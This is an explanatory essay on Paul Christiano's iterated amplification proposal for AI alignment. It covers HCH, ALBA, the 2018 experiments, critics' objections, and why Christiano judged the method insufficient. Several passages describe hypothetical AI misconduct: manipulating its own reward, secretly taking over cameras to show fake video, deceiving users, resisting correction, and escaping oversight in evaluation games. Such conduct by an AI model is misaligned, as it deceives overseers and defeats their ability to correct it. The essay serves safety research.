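# Paul Christiano on iterated amplification: what he has said it can and cannot do, 2016–2026

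## What iterated amplification is and what Christiano first claimed for it

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on work that no person can do or reliably judge. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving the parts to copies of an AI model, and a new model then learns to give the same answers directly. If all goes well, repeating these two steps should produce a model far more capable than the person who trained it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed the idea from 2016 onward. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team. By late 2021 he was at the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021).

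### The problem

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. A program can compute one for a game of Go, and a person can supply one for labelling photographs. Neither source works for designing a city's transit system, because a person cannot take in enough of the problem to tell an excellent plan from a merely plausible one, and the results take years to show. Developers can fall back on a proxy such as user-reported satisfaction. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) warned that a system optimizing hard for that proxy might keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

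In a 2018 80,000 Hours interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano gave the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics nobody can follow. People can either approve the design without understanding it and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them.

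In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano defined an AI as *aligned* with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition covers motive but not competence, so an aligned AI can still misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by mistake. An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes apples is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Christiano conceded that the definition was imprecise, because nobody could yet say exactly what "trying" or "what H wants" means for a trained network.

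A method is *competitive* if the aligned system costs little more, and performs little worse, than the best unaligned system built with the same technology. In February 2017 Christiano set a stricter goal, that the share of resources spent on alignment should shrink towards zero as systems grow more powerful. He argued that developers who spend heavily on safety lose ground to those who don't. He told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason the problem exists, though he then guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without any such pressure.

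Christiano used the phrase "prosaic AI alignment" in a November 2016 post to mean aligning AI systems built with known machine-learning methods, without new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance that such methods would reach general human ability at more than 10 percent, and argued that this was enough to make aligning such systems the main focus of research. The methods already existed, so work could start at once, and a researcher who could make no progress on aligning them in 2016 had little reason to expect it to be easier later.

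### HCH, an ideal to aim at

If people cannot judge an answer, it is unclear what "the right answer" means. Christiano replied with a thought experiment, which he first posted on 29 January 2016 and republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In it, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for the title.

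Christiano offered HCH as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly the verdict a person would reach with vastly more time and help. He added that it had plenty of problems. One is that the tree of questions has to end somewhere. If Hugh answers easy questions himself and splits hard ones into smaller ones, the answers pass back up the tree. If he passes every question on unchanged, no one ever answers it. In the comments on the republished post, Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition when the chain of questions never ends, and that someone would then have to rule out the bad solutions.

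HCH has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a copy receives one question, returns one answer and disappears. In the strong form, the person who asks can send follow-up messages to the same copy. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that worked on the same problem, describes how this works. Creating a copy returns a pointer, a short label for that copy. Each message to the copy returns a reply and a pointer to the copy's new state. Earlier states stay available, so the person can resume the conversation from any of them. A message can also contain pointers to other copies. The strong form therefore allows something closer to an organisation, in which one member can refer a colleague to a third, while the weak form allows only a hierarchy of single questions and answers.

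A commenter asked what such a tree could do with ten levels of people, each with a day to think and ten queries to the level below. That comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work, with no one thinking for longer than a day. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to start with no calculus and arrive at general relativity, at least if the people could use pointers. He added that most people were less optimistic, and he gave no derivation. His guess is an intuition about how far thinking can be divided into pieces, and much of the case for amplification depends on it.

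Nobody can build HCH, so Christiano also defined versions that a learning algorithm could run. In one, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. In another, a reinforcement learner (a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward) produces the output that a person would rate most highly after consulting the learner. In 2016 he suspected that the reinforcement version could probably match the full ability of the underlying algorithm and that the prediction version probably could not. He also thought that the more guarded the person at each node is, the more likely the system is to reflect that person's interests, but the less it can do.

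### From ALBA to the training loop

Christiano published ALBA, his explicit recipe for training such a system, in February 2016. It begins with a person, H, who judges the behaviour of a learning agent, A. An algorithm turns those judgments into a reward function, and A trains on it. A is then weaker than H but much faster. Next, H gets longer to consider each case, say an hour, and can consult A thousands of times in that period. H and A together are slow and expensive, but they should make better decisions than A alone. They supply the reward for a second agent, which is as fast as A and more capable. H then works with the second agent to supply the reward for a third, and the cycle continues.

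When Christiano restated the strategy in March 2017, he called ALBA one implementation of it and suggested collapsing the sequence into a single agent that helps oversee its own training, which he expected to be more practical. He warned that an agent able to influence its own reward could settle into manipulating it, because the manipulated reward would then reward more manipulation. To prevent this, H would sometimes have to judge without the agent's help or consult an older copy of it.

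The later name, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), comes from a guest post on Christiano's blog by Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy, which habryka (2018), in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, shared on the forum LessWrong that March. *Amplification* is the step in which a person solves a harder problem with the help of copies of the model. *Distillation* is the step in which a single fast model learns to reproduce what the slow combination does. Write M₀ for a model that has learned to answer as the person would unaided. Then for every later round:

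Mₙ = Distill(Amplify(H, Mₙ₋₁))

Each new model learns to match a person assisted by the previous one. In ALBA, the assisted person provided the new model's reward, whereas in the simplest form of IDA, the new model copies the assisted person's answers.

Christiano and colleagues sketched how people could break down the choice between two designs for a public transit system. If each person can ask three subquestions, the person at the top asks which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The person given the question about usefulness asks which groups of riders each design serves, how many passengers it can carry, and how well it runs. The person given that last question asks how often the system fails, how speeds and waiting times compare, and what the last mile of a journey costs. With four levels below the top, the tree holds 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121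 people.

Training never brings together the full tree of people that a model stands in for. To produce an answer for M₁ to learn from, one person asks M₀ three subquestions and combines the replies, so M₁ stands in for 1 + 3 = 4 people. M₂ learns from one person with three calls to M₁, so it stands in for 1 + 3 × 4 = 13. M₃ stands in for 40 people and M₄ for 121. In every round, each training answer takes one person's attention and three calls to the current model. Six more rounds, with the same work per answer, would bring the implied tree to 88,573 people.

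These counts assume that each model copies its teacher perfectly, which no trained model does. The finished model answers in one go, using whatever internal procedure training produced, and doesn't contain a tree. Christiano and colleagues considered this an advantage, because working through a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

The loop closely resembles AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, a comparison Christiano drew in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). In AlphaGo Zero, a search procedure consults a neural network many times to find a better move than the network would pick alone, and the network then learns to imitate the search. Christiano found this encouraging because researchers could try out candidate forms of amplification in an architecture that already worked. But the rules of Go determine who won, and amplification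 has no comparable external standard. The standard for a good answer about transit systems comes only from how the person divides the question and weighs the replies, so if the person does that badly, nothing outside the loop will correct it.

### The original case and its conditions

Christiano's argument that the process keeps a model aligned (in 2017 he said "benign") was structured like a proof by induction. The person at the start is aligned with their own wishes. If the current model is aligned, a team made up of a person who makes the decisions and several copies of the model as assistants should be aligned too. If training faithfully passes on the team's aims, the next model is also aligned, and the argument repeats. He said at the time that he had not formalised this argument and did not know whether anyone fully could.

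The overseer has to stay more capable than the model, or the problem in the particle accelerator example returns. A person working with several copies of the model, and with much more time, should be able to judge the work of a single copy. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that the hope was for the overseer "to always be smarter than the AI they're trying to train". By the end of training the person would contribute very little, and a few copies of the model would in effect oversee their own successor.

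Christiano gave a formula for the scheme's overhead, *a* + *b* × *c*, where *a* is the slowdown from learning the reward and making the agent reliable, *b* is the number of calls to the overseer for each call to the agent, and *c* is the resources one overseer call uses relative to one agent call. He wrote that he would have been happy with 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%, which allows an overseer that uses a thousand times the agent's resources if training consults it only once in ten thousand steps. These figures were targets, and he had measured none of them. He also noted that training many separate agents from scratch would multiply the resources needed and make the scheme unworkable.

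Christiano's conditions were demanding. Amplification must not introduce new aims as the team grows more capable. It must also have no ceiling: for every level of ability short of the maximum, amplifying some model below that level must produce a team above it, or progress stops there. The trained model must stay well-behaved on inputs unlike anything in its training data, which Christiano called the largest technical uncertainty in the plan. He also saw that small risks could compound. In the 121-person tree, suppose each of the 81 people at the bottom has a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning a harmful answer, and one such answer is enough to spoil the result. The risk at the top is then about 8 percent, and every extra level roughly triples it until it nears certainty. Later rounds would need some way to reduce the error.

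Christiano limited his argument to model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns behaviour directly without planning over a model of the world. Components that plan would need aligned versions of their own, which he expected to be an obstacle. Within these limits, he saw a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually train aligned agents as capable as the best model-free agents. A year later, in *Prize for probable problems*, he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed and acknowledged a "huge number of possible problems and missing pieces".

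### The 2018 experiment

By March 2017 Christiano had decided that he would learn more from a working implementation than from further conceptual work. He and his colleagues published the results in October 2018. They wanted to know whether a model could learn anything at all from the loop, because the answers it trains on change as the model changes, and early in training most of its subanswers are noise.

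"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, replacing the person with a short program, H, that split each question in a fixed way. Certain elementary questions always got the correct answer immediately, and all others went to the model, X.

| Task | Question for the model | How H split it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
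| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* rounds of a fixed shuffle of 64 items? | Do half the rounds, then the same number again, plus one more if *k* is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What value does a variable have, given 64 definitions that build on one another? | Look up its definition, evaluate the two variables in it, look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all six-bit strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
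| Union find | Which label belongs to the connected group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there, add 1 | 24,000 |

To find where an item ends up after thirteen rounds of the shuffle, H asks X where it is after six, asks where an item starting from that position is after six more, and looks up the final move directly. X can answer the six-round question only once it has learned the three-round one, so it learns the easy cases first and builds up to harder ones. To reduce the expert's workload, the researchers also trained a second network to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and used that network to generate most of the training data. They increased the puzzle size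 from 8 to 64, one step each time X reached 85 percent accuracy.

Amplification was compared with ordinary supervised learning, in which the same kind of model trains on correct answers. It solved all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown". Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H and no correct answers to the full questions. This saved only the expert's labour. X still trained on a great many questions, and each took about twice as much computation because the system had to generate the answer first. X was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was copying, and the amplified system at each depth was slightly less accurate than X one level down. Errors therefore accumulated, but slowly enough that amplification still solved these puzzles.

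That result shows that the training loop was stable without an external objective. Whether it carries over to questions about transit systems depends on whether people can divide such questions usefully, and Christiano and colleagues had arguments but no data that they can. They argued that a team of ten copies of a model needs to do only slightly better than one copy to provide a useful signal, and that copies have no office politics. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, illustrated the assumption with network security. A person who cannot defend a whole network can still separate attacks on the servers from attacks on the routers, ask how the two might interact, and tell whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. OpenAI described the idea as being in its "very early stages" and planned to bring in human participants later.

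The experiment gives almost no evidence about alignment. Alignment in Christiano's sense concerns what a system is trying to do, and the researchers scored only whether X's answers were right. H was a program with no wishes that X could follow or violate. Its decompositions were sound by construction, and X's answers could not flatter or mislead it as they might a person. The test puzzles were of the same kinds and sizes as the training puzzles, so the experiment did not test behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, Christiano's largest worry. An X that solved the shuffle by a shortcut of its own would also have scored exactly as well as one that followed H's steps, and because the researchers had an answer key throughout, they did not need to know which they had trained.

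## The critics' objections and Christiano's replies

The 2018 puzzles did not test alignment, so that part of the case rested on argument. Critics attacked that argument in posts and comment threads that Christiano often joined. The most detailed critique came in March 2018 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which looked for mathematical foundations for safe AI. He published it with Christiano's answers inserted between his own paragraphs.

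### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Yudkowsky objected that a system does not automatically inherit the good intentions of its members. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese text. The whole system might understand Chinese even though the person inside does not. Similarly, he argued, decent people who each operate one component of a computer cannot make its program decent if none of them can see what the program is doing.

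Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that uses information about the curvature of the error. Suppose each copy in the tree starts out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and then disappears. A person can get a feel for second derivatives by thinking of acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no metaphor that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. He could not see how the copies would invent it unless they were blindly following rules that added up to a mind none of them understood. They could not then act on their good intentions, because none of them could tell whether the technique was serving a good purpose.

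Christiano replied that he thought misalignment came from specific optimization pressures. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He was not arguing that a system is aligned just because its parts are. He conceded that aligned agents could together carry out an unaligned search. For instance, they might run something like an evolutionary process to find outputs they approve of, and a strong enough search would find outputs that fool them. Christiano thought the disagreement came from different views on how far thinking can be divided up. He hoped to settle it by experimenting on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results, but neither named such a task in the exchange.

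Christiano had given a further reason for optimism in *Corrigibility* (June 2017). An AI is *corrigible*, in his broad sense, if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He argued that this property tends to be self-correcting. An AI with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can still tell that the overseer would like it to have a more accurate one, so it will help to improve itself and will try to build successors that are closer to the overseer's wishes. He compared such an AI to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, who can stumble safely, rather than on a balance beam. If he was right, a team whose aims drifted during amplification would correct the drift, unless it was large enough to destroy corrigibility itself. He wrote that he should have been arguing for this property all along, instead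 of the vaguer "benign".

Whether an AI's corrigibility can repair itself depends on why the AI cooperates. If it accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values and finds cooperation useful, a slight difference in values would make the two adversaries. Christiano instead wanted an AI that acts on the overseer's present preferences, including the preference that it switch off when told to. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a later critique, makes a similar distinction. It argues that corrigibility, as originally defined, gives engineers the chance to improve an AI's other properties, but that nothing restores corrigibility itself.

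Yudkowsky agreed that corrigibility probably has a simple core, but he doubted that training on human-labelled examples would find it, because he considered deference unnatural for a capable mind. He also warned that an AI might seem corrigible while weak and then reinterpret the principle when it became smarter. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons, so that the AI would not treat it as a rule to examine and reinterpret. He admitted that his argument was informal, that some small changes to a mind would still make it lose its corrigibility, and that learned corrigibility could fail on unfamiliar inputs. He thought the odds were about even that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance.

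### Whether a trained model copies only its teacher

Yudkowsky was most interested in the scheme's use of imitation, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person. Ordinary training gives no such assurance, because it checks only whether an output has the wanted property, not whether it has other properties too. For example, a program that solves a Rubik's Cube might also manipulate the computer's memory to transmit phone signals, and testing its solutions would never reveal this.

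Imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, building a Go program that experts cannot tell from a particular master takes more skill than building one that beats him. Yudkowsky concluded that a learner able to imitate a person exactly would already be dangerously powerful, and that developers would need a way to trust it before amplification could begin. If they settled for a copy that people could not tell from the original, they would have no protection against flaws that people cannot detect.

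Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said that he did not rely on it. His copies could make many mistakes as long as they did no harmful optimization. He had two safeguards in mind. One was informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer judges a model's action with all the relevant information the model has about it. The other was a set of techniques for making a model reliable in the worst case: searching for inputs on which it behaves badly, proving that it won't, or understanding its internals well enough to see why it won't. An earlier idea was to train many varied predictors and discard any that proved unfaithful. By 2018 he had become pessimistic about it, and he accepted that a millionfold slowdown would make the scheme unworkable. If Yudkowsky could show that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible, Christiano wrote, "I'll be largely convinced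 that I'm doomed."

Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued over the same fear on Facebook in 2017. Yudkowsky said that natural selection had shaped genes and accidentally produced human minds with purposes of their own, and that any learner strong enough to predict complicated human judgments would produce something similar. Christiano agreed that this applied to an arbitrarily large black box. But he was optimistic because he expected ability to rise gradually during training, so people could build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before building one with an IQ of 200, and use the first to oversee the second. Buck Shlegeris, guessing at Yudkowsky's response, said that even the first learner in the sequence would have to be powerful enough to be dangerous. Christiano answered that the first learner would resemble existing systems, and he challenged critics to say what those systems could not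 do.

In a 2018 thread, one commenter observed that the overseeing team must be able to detect every harmful aim that training might introduce into the next model. Good performance on average does not guarantee that, so even a small gap in ability may be too large.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how likely a chain of this kind is to succeed. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and rated every model in both roles on the Elo scale used in chess. They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. In their calculation, each model that is successfully overseen becomes the overseer of a stronger one, and a single failure breaks the chain. The last column gives the chance of success when the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer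 in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the killer among them | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side from a transcript | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Both sides improve, the attackers faster | 10.0% |
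| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseers improve, the AI hardly changes | 9.4% |

Success became rarer when the model at the end of the chain was stronger still. The formula of Engels and colleagues can also be used to check Christiano's reply about small steps. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and an overseer and an opponent of equal ability are evenly matched. One 400-point jump then succeeds about 9 percent of the time, and two 200-point steps succeed only 6 percent of the time. If the game favours the overseer by 400 points, one jump succeeds 50 percent of the time, two steps 58 percent and four steps 52 percent. Small steps therefore help only when the overseer has an advantage, and even then too many steps lower the chance of success.

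Christiano wanted to give the overseer that advantage through extra copies, extra time and access to the model's internals. In the four games, no overseer could look inside its opponent. The researchers also told the opponents to misbehave, whereas Christiano was asking whether training would produce a model that misbehaves. And no model in the chain trained the next. The figures are strong evidence against relying on small steps alone, so Christiano's approach would depend mostly on informed oversight.

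### Whether many short pieces of thinking equal one long one

Yudkowsky was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for a day would ever invent the wheel, however many of them there were. He also offered a counterpart to the AlphaGo Zero comparison, in which a Go network plays somewhat better the longer it runs. A second network is trained to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 rounds, then runs on from there, and the process repeats. If the original network eventually stops improving, this process only reaches the same limit sooner, and no wins or losses from outside correct it. Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked, but he did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each had little time.

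When a later critic asked why anyone would expect HCH to match a long period of thought, Ajeya Cotra gave the example of buying a house. A buyer with unlimited time could compare every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities on safety, price and so on. Many copies of the buyer could divide up the same comparisons and pass their judgments upwards. Christiano said this was what he had in mind, and added, "We don't know if all will go well."

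House-hunting is easy to divide among copies because one can check prices without knowing what another has learned about safety. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* raised a harder case, in which someone works on a problem for months or years before the solution suddenly occurs to them. People cannot observe the mental processes behind such an insight, so they don't know how to divide them among copies. Christiano replied that imitating human expertise, or delegating the job to a person, raised problems of its own, and he did not think all of them had clean answers.

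He did argue that MIRI's programme faced a more severe version of the difficulty, because MIRI would have to reduce thinking to steps simple enough for a transistor, while amplification needed only steps a person could perform. A critic responded that the two projects were too different to compare. The critic said MIRI was trying to design an agent that could safely use any amount of computing power, and such a design would not show how a group of short-lived people with unclear values could split up an arbitrary task.

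Ought tried to replace these intuitions with data from human participants. By the end of 2018 it had two web applications (Ought 2018). In Mosaic, people answered questions by asking further questions. Relay dropped that structure to see how people would choose to divide a task. In Ought's next experiment, people checked arguments (Ought 2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges rejected any step, the claim counted as false.

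Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Participants who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. With the scoring rule tuned to keep false claims out, 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones were accepted when participants saw the fullest version of the arguments. That is an accuracy of 69 percent, compared with 55 percent for the bare claims under the same tuning. But Ought had fitted the rule to the same data, and with two other reasonable settings the accuracy fell to 59 and 55 percent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step.

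Under one setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Signs of their real age were scattered through the review, in details such as one character's college degree, and no short quotation could convey them. Someone who read the whole review would probably have caught the mistake.

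The experiment is only indirect evidence about Christiano's guess about general relativity. Experts who had read everything wrote all the arguments, and the largest had only a few steps, so the participants were checking a division of the problem that someone else had made. Christiano's claim was also about millions of person-days, so a failure by a few dozen people would not refute it. The experiment did show that context can disappear when people divide even a one-page review.

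### Whether errors and manipulation spread

If each person in the 121-person tree independently has a 1 percent chance of making an error that spoils the answer, the chance that nobody makes one is 0.99¹²¹, or about 30 percent.

Christiano had proposed a remedy called *reliability amplification* in October 2016. Three copies of an agent discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the proposals it approves of. The system then picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If two sound copies can always recognise each other's proposals as sound, the group fails only when at least two of the three are bad. If each copy is bad with probability ε, the probability that at least two are bad is 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03 percent when ε is 1 percent. A tree of 121 such groups would then finish without an error about 96 percent of the time.

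That is the best case. Engineers use the same method to make computers reliable, but a calculation has one right answer, which every working machine should produce, while a decision may have many. Christiano considered an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers cannot recognise one another's as good, voting cannot bring the failure rate below 1 percent. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the other two could also steer the discussion, and arguing leaves all three less time to think. Reliability amplification would therefore reduce capability somewhat, just as capability amplification somewhat reduces reliability. Christiano thought it plausible, though far from certain, that alternating the two would improve both overall. If it did not, he wrote, cascading failures could well be fatal to the whole approach.

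Voting does not help against an input that misleads every copy in the same way. To deal with such inputs, Christiano wanted *security amplification*, a way to make a team harder to manipulate than its members. His candidate, meta-execution, limits how much of an input any one copy sees, hoping that each piece is too small to corrupt the copy that reads it. Eric Langlois won $3,000 from *Prize for probable problems* for an argument that this would protect the members but leave the team exposed. Copies that store information and pass it on can together act as a general-purpose computer, so an attacker might find an input that makes the team run a hostile program even if no single copy reads anything suspicious. William Saunders added that copies that see so little of the input would be worse at noticing the attack.

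The largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for arguing that corrigibility would be hard to learn in small pieces, because a copy needs context to judge whether someone is being misled and meta-execution removes that context. Christiano said he had already had to lower his goals for security amplification because of an earlier comment, though he believed a slightly different form of the scheme was still viable.

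In *AMA*, an open question-and-answer session in 2021, a questioner raised a worry with Christiano about the people in the tree. Everyone cares about some things more than the question in front of them, and a model that predicts a person well enough would learn this too. Given enormous resources, the model might do what that person would most like to do with them, which could include deceiving users for their own good. The questioner expected this especially of rational, altruistic people, whom a developer would want to amplify.

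Christiano mostly did not consider this a major issue. "H" would be a working process with contractors, managers and discussions of difficult cases, rather than an isolated individual, and developers would collect data on the kinds of questions that mattered. The people would make few value judgments, and most of their errors would not add up to a large-scale plan. He was more concerned that heavily optimized outputs from a model might drive people to behave badly, whatever their motives. The questioner still objected that someone who would prefer to use the system for a greater good, and who answers plainly only to stay on the project, is already concealing an aim, and that a model could learn the concealment along with the answers. Christiano's reply fits a supervised workforce better than it fits the idealised HCH, which has no managers.

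### Whether "aligned" means anything apart from capability

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, thought ALBA was good in practice but had conceptual problems in principle. He imagined a reward that matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in the few strange ones that people think to test. Each agent passes this reward on unchanged to a more capable successor. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to take over, and its overseer agrees to this because the two share an objective. The agent then pushes the world into untested circumstances, where maximizing the reward is disastrous. Armstrong could say that alignment failed at the last agent, at the first, or with the person who began the process. He concluded that "aligned" has no clear meaning unless one also says how capable the agent is.

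Christiano thought it reasonable to doubt his abstractions and called them a likely place for the whole approach to break down. But he believed the objection no longer held once "aligned" meant trying one's best to do what people want. By that definition, an agent has not tried its best if it gives its successor a goal that people would plainly see conflicts with their interests. He thought he could make sense of someone trying to help a person without knowing everything that person wants. He said a model trained on labelled examples was already doing roughly what he wanted, although it was weak and might "generalize catastrophically to unseen situations".

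Armstrong replied that this last clause probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano answered that a model can fail in new situations even when it has trained on a perfect reward, so this was a general machine learning problem that could be studied separately. Armstrong disagreed because he saw no need for a scheme as complicated as ALBA if nothing was wrong with the reward. Another commenter thought Armstrong had misread ALBA, in which the reward changes because each amplified overseer can consider more consequences than the last and should give better feedback in unfamiliar circumstances. That answers Armstrong's example only if the overseer improves before the agent reaches those circumstances.

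Jessica Taylor raised a different objection about vagueness in 2017, in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*. She shared many of Christiano's intuitions and expected corrigibility to be an important tool. But she held that nobody could analyse ALBA formally, because theorists had no model of a reasoner with limited computing power under which HCH would work. Even with such a model, they would still have to show that people fit it. She found it plausible that each part of ALBA worked but did not see how to prove it. Christiano did not expect to need a full theory of limited reasoners. For capability amplification, he was aiming for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, backed by very good evidence.

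In the comments on Taylor's post, Christiano said that an aligned AI need not share the values people would reach after long reflection. It had to be competent and to help people stay in control while they reflected. A critic objected that an AI that cannot work out a person's considered values is incompetent in at least one respect, so Christiano would need a definition of competence that such an AI could still meet. Christiano replied that competence could be tested empirically, and that it was harder to show that a process was not optimizing for something bad. He thought this still looked easier than proving that the process reasons correctly, though he did not know how to formalize either.

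## Why Christiano concluded that amplification was not enough

In March 2021 Christiano published *My research methodology*, an essay on how he searches for alignment methods. In the comments, alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked him what had changed his mind about iterated amplification. Shah recalled that people had raised hard cases early on, such as translation by people who know only one of the two languages, and that Christiano had kept working on it anyway.

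Christiano replied that he had always been able to tell a story about how amplification might fail, except perhaps midway through writing the ALBA post, when his optimism may have peaked. By the time he finished it, he had such a story. Until mid-2017 he still found it plausible that something like amplification would work "without too many big changes". By early 2018 he thought it needed "more fundamental extra ingredients". He said his views had changed slowly after 2016 partly because he was doing more applied work. He also denied that he was now returning to theory because he had decided the algorithms weren't ready. He had put theory aside to help get applied work going, and had generally expected to go back.

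That is what he remembered in 2021. In public he had given the basic strategy odds of perhaps 50 percent in 2017 and acknowledged missing pieces in 2018. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, interviewed him in August 2019. The summary of *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes him as "relatively optimistic" about iterated amplification, but his own words in the transcript are more guarded. Asked what would follow if advanced AI did not come from present methods, he expected many of the same subproblems to return. He doubted that the final algorithm would look anything like the pseudocode he could then write for amplification.

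In June 2020 Christiano wrote that amplification was unlikely to be a scalable solution on its own, but in the same post he called it by far the best concrete strategy to scale up. When a reader asked whether he had grown more pessimistic, he said he hadn't and was trying to pin down the hard cases.

These statements are compatible if he was optimistic about amplification as a line of research but doubted that the existing method was complete. The date is harder to confirm. Someone who read his posts in 2018 would have known that pieces were missing but had little reason to think he considered them fundamental. Christiano said in 2021 that his more recent posts had largely set out views he already held.

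### One plausible story of failure

Christiano judged amplification by an unusually strict standard. In *My research methodology* he called an AI *egregiously misaligned* if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wanted a competitive training method for which nobody could tell a plausible story ending in egregious misalignment. So he alternated between proposing a method and imagining how it could fail. A single plausible story of failure was enough to make him look for a better method, even if the story was unlikely.

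He applied this first to plain human feedback. Suppose an AI predicts what a set of cameras will record under each possible plan, and chooses the plan whose predicted video people rate most highly. It might find a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows people fake video more attractive than any real future. Christiano thought something like this would probably happen eventually, though he was far from certain. He could find nothing in the story that contradicted what he knew about the world, so he ruled the method out.

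Christiano thought it was quicker to think of one failure than to work out how a method will behave in practice, and that a method that survives should work whatever future networks are like. He put the chance of finding such a method at 25 to 50 percent. A few weeks later, he put the odds of an algorithm that looks on paper as though it should just work at about 50–50, and said that most people around him thought this much less likely.

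In 2019, Christiano gave AI Impacts a milder picture of what would probably happen. He said that failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10 percent worse in expectation, a figure he admitted he had made up. He saw a reasonable chance that there was no real problem, and a reasonable chance that developers could cope with one just by trying. So when he concluded that amplification was not enough, he meant that it could fail in a plausible situation, without predicting that it would. He had discussed these problems with Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI, and thought Irving had never worried about them as much, partly because Irving wanted something good enough to work.

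Shah doubted that he could apply the method himself. For any algorithm, he could tell a story in which the designers overlooked some circumstance, the model learned a rule that fails there, and disaster followed. Christiano wanted the story to include what the rule is and why it leads the model to do harm. He conceded that at some point he has to stop adding detail and decide that the story is plausible enough. The method therefore depends a good deal on his judgment, and its conclusions are more convincing when each step of the story is ordinary.

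### Learning a language from a billion sentences

In Christiano's translation example, which he remembered first discussing at a workshop in about 2016, a model learns a language by training on, say, a billion sentences. No one in the amplification tree knows the language, so the tree has to learn it from the same sentences.

With ten branches per person, the tree needs nine levels below the top for a billion people at the bottom to read one sentence each. That makes about 1.1 billion people in total, as many as in the tree Christiano had guessed could get from no calculus to general relativity. The people at the bottom report what they notice, such as which words occur together. Everyone above them merges ten reports into one and passes it up.

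The reports soon become enormous because nobody knows in advance which clues will matter, so a report on half the data has to preserve nearly all of them. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, not counting longer phrases or grammar.

In training, a model replaces the lower levels of this tree and has to answer questions such as "What do the first 500 million sentences suggest about this word?" Christiano objected that the model would have to either memorise the reports, which are too large, or work each one out afresh, which would take far more computation than it has when it answers. The 2018 puzzles did not raise this difficulty because every subanswer was a single number or label.

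Ordinary training avoids this problem by adjusting the network's weights after each batch of sentences and discarding the intermediate results. The trained network can translate, but it holds no record of the evidence for any particular translation, so a person has nothing to break into parts and check.

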